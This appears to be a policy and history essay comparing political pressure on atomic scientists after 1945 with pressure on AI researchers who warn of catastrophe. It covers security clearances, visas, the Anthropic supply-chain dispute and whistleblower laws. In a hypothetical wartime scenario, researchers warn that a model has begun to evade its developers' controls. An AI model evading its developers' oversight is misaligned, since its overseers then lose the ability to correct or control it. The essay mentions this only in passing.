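The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In October 1982, according to Siegel, Ronald Reagan said the movement was driven by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating many sincere people. He was not calling the marchers disloyal, and because he had already granted their sincerity, they could hardly refute him by proving it.

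The charge had some basis, because the Soviet-backed World Peace Council funded some Western peace groups. But the House Intelligence Committee investigated, and its chairman said that Soviet agents had "no significant influence on the nuclear freeze movement". The committee had a Democratic majority, so Reagan's supporters had some reason to discount the finding, but they did not produce evidence that overturned it. The accusation did not stop the movement. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, and in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

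The evidence about AI looks similar so far. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had shut down two covert networks linked to China, which had used ChatGPT to write fake posts about AI's energy use and about tariffs. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) says the campaigns failed to catch on. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a social media analysis company, had followed opposition to data centers for a year and seen no large or organised foreign campaign. Graphika noted two exceptions, a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies and some Facebook pages that may exist only to make money.

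All of this evidence concerns data centers, which many Americans oppose because of electricity prices. It is not about the researchers who warn of extinction, whose beliefs come largely from their own work. Trump's post treated opponents of data centers and these researchers as part of a single conspiracy, so evidence of Chinese interest in one group can seem to count against the other.

Sacks is probably right that China has no campaign for a pause, but this proves little about America, because the Chinese Communist Party does not tolerate independent political movements. In the summer of 1982, huge crowds marched in New York for a nuclear freeze. Moscow had no such marches, but that was not a sign that the Soviets had organised the ones in New York. When a small group of Soviet citizens founded an independent peace group in Moscow that summer, the authorities put one of its founders in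 a psychiatric hospital.

In November 2025 Sacks had blamed Americans, describing a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how charity can do the most good (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a pause and has traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. The money is real and matters when judging how broad the support for these groups is, but it does not explain the views of researchers who are paid by the companies they criticise. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

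Sacks has a different explanation for the companies. According to *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明* (历史的进城, 2026), a Chinese account of his remarks, he called Amodei's essay an alibi. He thought Anthropic was pushing towards self-improving AI as fast as anyone and wanted to be able to say later that it had tried to stop. This is a charge of hypocrisy, which is fair to raise about any business that sells a product it calls dangerous. The charge fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his shares and accused Anthropic of much the same thing.

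Sacks also does not object to every kind of slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow themselves down if they wished. He did, however, oppose a system of government approval for new models.

### Are they agents?

Some people have accused opponents of data centers of working for China. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor with money in a large data center project in Utah, claimed that two groups there were working for the Chinese government. The groups denied it. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* calls the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign thin and notes that many promoters of the theory have investments in AI. Trump has not been consistent on the question. In June he denied that China was funding the opposition, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is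 funding data center opposition movement in US*, although Republican House committee chairmen were alleging that it was.

Members of Congress have also called for investigations. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against American AI infrastructure that he said was linked to China (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). In September two House Republicans urged the tax authorities to look into nonprofits over the same issue (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

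The House Ways and Means Committee has also subpoenaed groups that received money through the network of Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. Two of them accused the committee of McCarthyism (Dorgan, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*, 2026). By October, three groups faced a deadline to hand over records, and investigators were threatening to question 21 people under oath (WBAP, *Chinese Communist Party-Linked Nonprofits Took Millions In Donations. Now Congress Wants Answers*, 2026).

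Whether the comparison with the 1950s is fair depends on the questions the committee asks. Congress has good reason to find out whether a tax-exempt group is hiding foreign money, and bank records can show whether it is. HUAC had no such evidence against Edward Condon and relied on his opinions about Soviet science instead. The current inquiries target political nonprofits, not AI researchers.

### What has happened to the people who warned?

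Lichtenberg's list of prominent safety departures since 2023 contains only resignations, and he mentions no lost clearance or visa. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Such a list covers only famous people who wanted attention. It would miss someone whose manager quietly took them off a project or whose visa application stalled, just as a list of HUAC's witnesses misses John Mauchly.

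The closest case to a researcher being fired for a warning is that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. He said that one reason was a memo he had sent to the board, warning that the company's defences against Chinese spies were inadequate. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal and said he had leaked information.

In early 2026 the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The designation is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might spy on or sabotage the military. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the move, finding that the government was probably retaliating for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined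 to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. In mid-September, ABC News still described the Pentagon as trying to label the company a security risk.

Officials objected to the conditions Anthropic set on a contract, and its warnings about extinction were at most in the background. Even so, they used a label designed for hostile suppliers in a dispute over how the government should use a technology, though nobody had shown that the company was working for an enemy. The Atomic Energy Commission did something similar when it made Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb part of a security case.

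The government also took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, according to Parekh, and then restricted OpenAI's. Because it acted against both companies, retaliation against Anthropic is not the obvious explanation.

Private companies can put pressure on critics too. In 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, to find out whether he was secretly funding them. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for one of the groups, Encode, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that also demanded his private messages with legislators about a California AI safety law. OpenAI answered that Encode had entered the lawsuit on Musk's side and should expect questions about its funding. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. The subpoenas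 contained no accusation of disloyalty to the country, but small organisations had to spend time and legal fees answering them, and the demand for messages about legislation went well beyond asking who funded the groups.

### How far the two situations match

| | Atomic scientists, 1945–54 | AI researchers, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs them | Federal laboratories, AEC contractors, or universities that often relied on AEC money | Mostly private companies that compete for staff |
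| Who holds the secrets | The government, which decided by law who could see them | Mainly the companies, which protect them through contracts |
| Did a hostile party have members among them? | Yes. Some had been Communists, and a few of those spied | Nobody has shown anything comparable among those who warn |
| Do their leaders share the warnings? | Divided. Oppenheimer and Lilienthal shared many of them; Groves and Strauss did not | Several company heads do, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive do not |

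AI researchers have more protection from the government than atomic scientists did because their employers are different. One agency could shut a physicist out of all atomic work by refusing him a clearance. An AI researcher who falls out with one company can apply to another, and most of the work requires no clearance. But the companies control researchers' shares and access, and a researcher who resigns soon lacks current information. Much of the current concern is about models the companies have not released. Officials told critics of the hydrogen bomb that they did not know the secret facts, and within a year or so a company could say the same to Coxon.

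A more important difference is that AI researchers who warn of catastrophe have no equivalent of the Communist Party to be accused of joining. HUAC's most powerful question was whether a witness had been a party member, because a truthful answer could end a career and a false one could lead to prison. Asking an AI researcher about joining a campaign for a pause would do less damage, because such a campaign is legal and public. Suspicion could instead fall on people born in China, who do a good deal of the research at American companies. Qian Xuesen lost his career in America in much this way.

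Espionage does happen at AI companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China, where he had been setting up a business. He was not known for warning about AI risks, so checking who had signed safety petitions would have done little to help investigators find him.

Condon's accusers could treat him as an eccentric or a dupe, but Trump has to explain why the heads of the companies agree with so much of what Coxon said. He mocked their business sense, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks said they were preparing an excuse. Neither man accused the executives of working for China. The executives' agreement with Coxon probably gives employees some protection, since it is hard to single out a researcher as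 disloyal for repeating what his chief executive has published. That protection would weaken if the executives changed their minds.

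## What could happen to AI researchers who warn during a war, and what does the history advise?

An AI researcher who calls for a joint halt with China is asking for a policy the president dislikes, but during a war with China, the researcher would be asking for a deal with the enemy. Suppose that China blockades Taiwan and American and Chinese ships fire on each other. The US government tells the leading AI companies to use their best models for cyber defence and targeting. It relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. Three researchers then write in a public letter that the newest model has begun to evade its developers' controls, and that Washington should offer Beijing a mutual halt to training anything stronger.

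One signer is an American engineer who has just received a security clearance for the military work. Another, at the same company, is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The third is a university professor who has never held a clearance. None has leaked anything, but the government could pressure each of them without proving disloyalty.

### The engineer's clearance

Few AI researchers need a security clearance today, but military contracts bring clearances with them. Before its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

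The test the engineer must pass comes from Eisenhower's. Officials must find that giving him access is clearly consistent with national security, and resolve any doubt against him. Guidelines that took effect in 2017 list thirteen kinds of concern, including foreign influence, dishonesty, debt, heavy drinking and careless handling of protected information. Opposing a weapon is not one of them, but officials who disliked the letter could ask whether he had discussed a halt with colleagues in China, and whether he had left any of those conversations off a form.

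Courts rarely ask whether a clearance decision was right. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance over old convictions and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not second-guess the refusal. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, that predicting who might betray secrets is the agency's job, and that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". Judges have been more willing to ask whether an agency followed its own rules or violated the Constitution. Under a 1995 executive order, the engineer should receive written reasons, a chance to reply with a lawyer's help, and an appeal. The head of an agency can withhold these steps by determining that they would harm national security.

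Since January 2025 the Trump administration has often skipped them. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of 15 people, including Joe Biden and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers. In April he ordered them to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency in 2020 and vouched for the integrity of that year's election, which Trump lost. In August the administration revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

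Zaid sued. His clients had included the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that Trump had once said the whistleblower's lawyer should be sued, "maybe for treason". In December 2025 the judge blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the judge accepted that courts cannot overrule the government's prediction about who is a security risk, but held that they can examine how the government reached it. Zaid had received no individual process, and the judge thought Zaid would probably prove that officials had retaliated against him for his clients. He got his access back in January 2026, and the government appealed.

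The government takes a very broad view of its power over clearances. In May 2026 the same appeals court heard the related case of four law firms that Trump had penalised. *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer said judges could not review a clearance order even if it targeted all Asians or all Catholics. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* says the government seemed most confident about its clearance argument, because courts have usually deferred to the government on access to secrets.

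The engineer might do worse than Zaid even if the appeals court upholds Zaid's victory. Zaid won largely because officials gave him no hearing. If an agency sent the engineer a list of his Chinese contacts and let him answer, a judge would have little to review, even if officials had opened the file only because of the letter.

The case of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, is closer to a technical warning. He told newspapers in 2026 that he worried about how quickly the government had converted a jet donated by Qatar for the president's use. On 7 August a Pentagon spokesman said on social media that Kendall had disclosed classified information about the aircraft and had lost his clearance. Kendall denies disclosing any. *Former Air Force Secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (Military Times, 2026) quotes Zaid, now his lawyer, as saying that the Pentagon had not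 specified which information it meant. If the Pentagon is right, Kendall broke a rule that binds everyone with a clearance. Outsiders cannot judge whether it is, because the evidence is secret.

### Pressure through the company

The government can also put pressure on researchers through their employers. Trump's order against Krebs directed agencies to suspend clearances at companies connected with him, including SentinelOne, the security firm where he worked. He resigned within a week. In the 1950s New York University withdrew Edward Condon's job offer amid rumours that it would lose federal money. A modern company with military contracts would have a similar reason to ask its staff to stop signing letters.

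Courts have disagreed over how far the government may punish a company itself. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by calling it a supply-chain risk. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The judge wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

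A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on buying secure technology (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Anthropic's model posed a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

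The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026), they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. Judges would presumably give the military's needs even more weight in a war with China.

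### Vetting the laboratory

Foreign spies have good reason to target AI laboratories. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith imagined China's army using a stolen American model to knock US forces offline during a Taiwan crisis. He pointed out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and that AI laboratories are far more open than Los Alamos was. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material.

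Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained to senators why insiders matter. A finished model is a file of perhaps several terabytes, so stealing one is hard but possible. The methods for training a model may fit into a sentence or two, and they often move between companies in the heads of researchers who change jobs (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*), which a firewall cannot prevent.

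Feith asked for government "investigative and vetting support" for the laboratories. He also wanted companies to watch for suspicious conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual use of privileged access, while protecting civil liberties. Witnesses at another House Intelligence hearing, on 21 July, mostly asked for more counterintelligence resources, not staff screening. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it. So the United States does not yet have a loyalty program for AI laboratories, but a war could bring one quickly.

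How well vetting works depends on how many people it covers. Among a million federal workers, a very accurate check would flag about 111 innocent people for every spy if one worker in 10,000 were a spy. If instead 10,000 people worked with the most sensitive models and ten were spies, again an invented figure, the same check would flag nine spies and about 100 innocent people. Investigators could look properly at 109 people, but they would still ruin many innocent people's careers if they treated a flag as proof of guilt. Vetting people who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is therefore easier to defend than vetting everyone at the company. Vetting also does nothing about outsiders. Toner's other examples of theft involved hackers who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and into a supplier of training data in 2026.

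A security office looking for a spy would learn much more by checking who had downloaded what, and it could do this without asking anyone's opinion of the war. The engineer's politics and his letter would not help.

### The Chinese researcher's visa

The Chinese signer is more vulnerable than her American colleagues because she needs permission to stay. If the company dismisses her, she generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. The State Department can revoke a visa at its discretion, and courts rarely interfere. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to her country. Officials could therefore also shut her out of the work by extending the controls to more kinds of AI research.

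In a declared war, the president could also use the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to detain and deport citizens of the enemy country who have not become Americans, without showing that they did anything wrong. General Groves relied on the same legal category when he called Leo Szilard an "enemy alien" in 1942. The Act requires a declared war, an invasion or a threatened invasion. The United States might fight over Taiwan without declaring war, and the president's lawyers would then have to stretch the Act's meaning to use it.

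Some officials already want to restrict sensitive research by nationality. In February 2025 Paul Dabbar, a former senior Energy Department official, suggested that senators consider extending a ban on citizens of adversary countries at the three nuclear weapons laboratories to all 17 of the department's laboratories. He argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to hand over information when their government demands it. Another witness, the former counterintelligence officer Anna Puglisi, agreed that Beijing targets Chinese people abroad but said the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity needed protection. Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe had come from enemy countries (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025).

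Suspicion has also fallen on American citizens. In 1967, eleven days after China tested a hydrogen bomb sooner than expected, FBI headquarters told its field offices that spying must be part of the explanation. The Intercept's *The FBI's China Obsession* describes the program that followed, which ran until at least 1978. The FBI proposed an index of ethnic Chinese scientists, and its New York office opened as many as 200 files on students. Harry Sheng, an engineer and naturalised citizen who had fought against Mao's army, visited his sick mother in China in 1973. Agents questioned him, his employer laid him off in 1975, and he never held a permanent engineering job again. If a Chinese AI model suddenly overtook American ones during a war, officials might well assume theft again.

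The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, was the largest recent attempt to prosecute technology theft for China. It won some clear cases, but MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in late 2021 and found that only about a quarter of the 148 defendants had been convicted. Many of the others were abroad, so the low conviction rate does not mean they were innocent. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had also moved from theft towards charging professors with failing to declare Chinese grants or posts. They dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

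An earlier study, cited by The Intercept, compared 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act. Of the defendants with Chinese names, 21 per cent were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, about twice the rate for other defendants. That gap is consistent with prosecutors charging defendants with Chinese names on weaker evidence, though the cases may have differed in other ways. When the Justice Department closed the initiative in February 2022, it said it had found no bias in individual decisions but accepted that many people saw bias in the program.

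### What the professor may publish

The professor has no clearance to lose and needs no visa. Most of what he knows about AI is not legally secret either. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. An exception is restricted data about nuclear weapons, which is secret from the moment someone writes it down, even at home with no government help. Congress has created no such category for AI, but it could in a war, and a loose definition might cover the safety tests that a warning depends on.

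Other laws already limit what he can use. If someone in the company gave him military plans, the Espionage Act could apply even if nobody had marked them secret, because it covers information relating to national defence. If he received the company's training methods, he could face a trade-secrets case. A federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and building a dangerous model may not violate any law.

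### Protections for people who report a danger

Toner told the senators that existing whistleblower laws leave AI staff "largely unprotected", because those laws focus on illegal conduct. Federal law does forbid officials from revoking a security clearance in retaliation for a proper report to a supervisor, an inspector general or Congress. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more of them.

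| | Federal rule on clearances | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Took effect on 1 January 2026 | Still a proposal when Toner testified in April 2026 |
| Who benefits | People who hold clearances | Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest models | Employees and contractors who work on AI |
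| What they may report | Lawbreaking, abuse of power or a specific danger to public safety | A specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Security failures, lawbreaking and serious dangers that are not yet illegal |
| To whom | Approved recipients inside government | State or federal authorities, or managers | Regulators, Congress or managers |
| Main gap | Employees cannot take the claim to court | Leaves out many staff, and risks from lawful federal activity | Does not cover going to the press |

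None of these laws covers the letter in the scenario, because the signers addressed the public. If the engineer had first gone to an inspector general, he could have claimed protection. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. SB 53 might have helped the Chinese researcher if managing critical safety risks was part of her job. It would not have stopped the State Department from revoking her visa, since a state cannot control federal decisions. SB 53 might not have applied if the danger arose from the military's lawful use of the model. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, which makes SB 53's protection less certain.

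### Be exact with security officers

The advice this history supports most strongly is to tell investigators the truth. Officials who disliked Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb needed other grounds to act against him, and he had given them some in 1943 by lying about Haakon Chevalier. Lying to a federal investigator is now a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and a false answer on a clearance form can count against someone for life.

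But honest answers can also harm the person who gives them and the people they name. An engineer who lists every Chinese colleague gives investigators derogatory information about himself and the names of other people to investigate. Frank Oppenheimer lost his post after telling HUAC the truth, though an earlier public denial also counted against him. Bernard Peters suffered because Robert Oppenheimer had passed on alarming opinions about him to a security officer.

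Being exact therefore includes saying only what one knows. The engineer can report what he saw a colleague do without guessing at the colleague's loyalty. He can correct a mistake in writing as soon as he notices it, and he can talk to a lawyer before an interview. He may lose his clearance if he openly refuses to answer a question, but inventing an answer would probably harm him more.

### Keep dissent apart from the handling of secrets

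When a critic has a clean security record, his opponents have to argue about his views. Henry Smyth could defend Oppenheimer in 1954 because years of surveillance had found no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. This is one reason for researchers to protect real secrets even when they think the policy is disastrous. A stronger reason is that publishing some AI secrets, such as a model's weights, a method for making a pathogen or an unrepaired flaw in a power grid, could cause the kind of harm the researcher is warning about. Anyone who holds classified information also has a legal duty to keep it from people without clearance.

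Officials can classify the warning itself, as the Army did with Szilard's petition, so a researcher who waits for permission to speak may not get it until the war is over.

Toner's testimony offers a partial solution. She listed information that companies could disclose with little risk to their trade secrets, such as results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model safe, and how much of their own research AI is doing. She suggested giving details too sensitive for the public to the government or an independent auditor. A researcher could take secret evidence to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and tell the public only what is already open. This would work badly if those officials ignored him, as officials ignored Szilard. It would still be better than publishing something that helps an enemy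 or a terrorist, and he could truthfully say that he had kept the rules.

### Keep some critics outside the clearance system

Szilard could publish a letter to Stalin because he had a university salary and no security clearance to lose. When Truman ordered government advisers not to discuss the hydrogen bomb in November 1949, the people who knew most about it went quiet. In the scenario, the professor could keep speaking out after the engineer had lost his job.

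The weakness of this arrangement is that outsiders lack inside information. Szilard had no access to the secret debate over the hydrogen bomb, and he made his broadcast about it after Truman had decided. Critics of nuclear testing did better because they could measure fallout themselves, but nobody outside a company can measure what an unreleased model does. Outsiders can also face pressure. The State Department refused Linus Pauling a passport although he did no secret work.

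Keeping critics outside will help most if they can get good information without a clearance. That means getting companies to publish test results and let independent researchers examine models while it is still politically easy. If publication stopped when a war began, outsiders would at least know what the last published tests had found and could ask why it had stopped.

### Settle the procedures before a crisis

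In 1948 the AEC judged Robert Vought and others at Oak Ridge while it was still writing its hearing rules. AI companies could avoid this by deciding now who may suspend a researcher's access, how soon the researcher must receive written reasons, who hears the appeal, and whether the researcher is still paid in the meantime. They could also decide what to do if the government asks them to remove someone and gives no reason.

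The obvious objection is that officials broke their own rules in Oppenheimer's hearing and still revoked his security clearance. The Energy Department did not admit the violations until 2022. An administration fighting a war would be under even more pressure to hurry.

But judges can enforce written procedures even when they will not rule on the security question itself. This helped Zaid, and it helped Anthropic in California, where the government conceded procedural errors. In 2026 a divided federal appeals court also ruled that intelligence officers dismissed over their work on diversity programs must be allowed to appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. Procedures do not guarantee a fair result, but without them people usually have no case to bring to court.

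### Defend colleagues together

The Los Alamos scientists who protested over Oppenheimer were probably safe because there were so many of them. Employees at AI companies may have similar strength while their skills are scarce, and their joint appeal in July 2026 showed they can organise.

Collective defence has failed too. The Los Alamos protest did not restore Oppenheimer's clearance, and the support of nine Nobel Prize winners did not spare Condon years of further reviews. Signing a petition can also make scientists targets, as the Army's sorting of Szilard's petitioners into "Important" and "Not Important" suggests. A group that vouches for a colleague's innocence will lose credibility if he turns out to be a spy.

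The scientists chose to defend fair procedure and leave the question of guilt to others, as the Federation's committee did in 1953. This approach is sound within its limits, but it is too timid when officials openly punish someone for an opinion, because then nobody needs a secret file to judge the case. American citizens should also sign first, because asking the Chinese researcher to sign in solidarity would expose her to a risk that they do not share.

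### Argue from the national interest

During a war, officials are more likely to listen to a warning about danger to their own forces than to one about danger to humanity. Opponents of a crash hydrogen bomb program made military arguments as well as moral ones. Lee DuBridge, for example, calculated that atomic bombs would do nearly as well for most targets. Anthropic made a similar argument when it told the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough to choose and kill targets without human control. The engineer in the scenario could say that if a model evades its developers, it may also evade American commanders.

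This argument did not save Oppenheimer or Anthropic's Pentagon contract, and it has drawbacks. Jessica Wang criticized the atomic scientists for constantly proclaiming their loyalty, because by doing so they accepted the government's right to demand proof of it. An appeal to American advantage also sounds odd coming from the Chinese researcher, and could make it harder for scientists in Beijing to repeat the warning at home.

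If America and China agreed to halt AI development and China secretly broke the agreement, America could end up worse off. Researchers who deny this will lose the trust of the officials they need to persuade. They would do better to admit the risk, explain how the two governments might check each other's data centers, and say how long America could safely wait for an answer.
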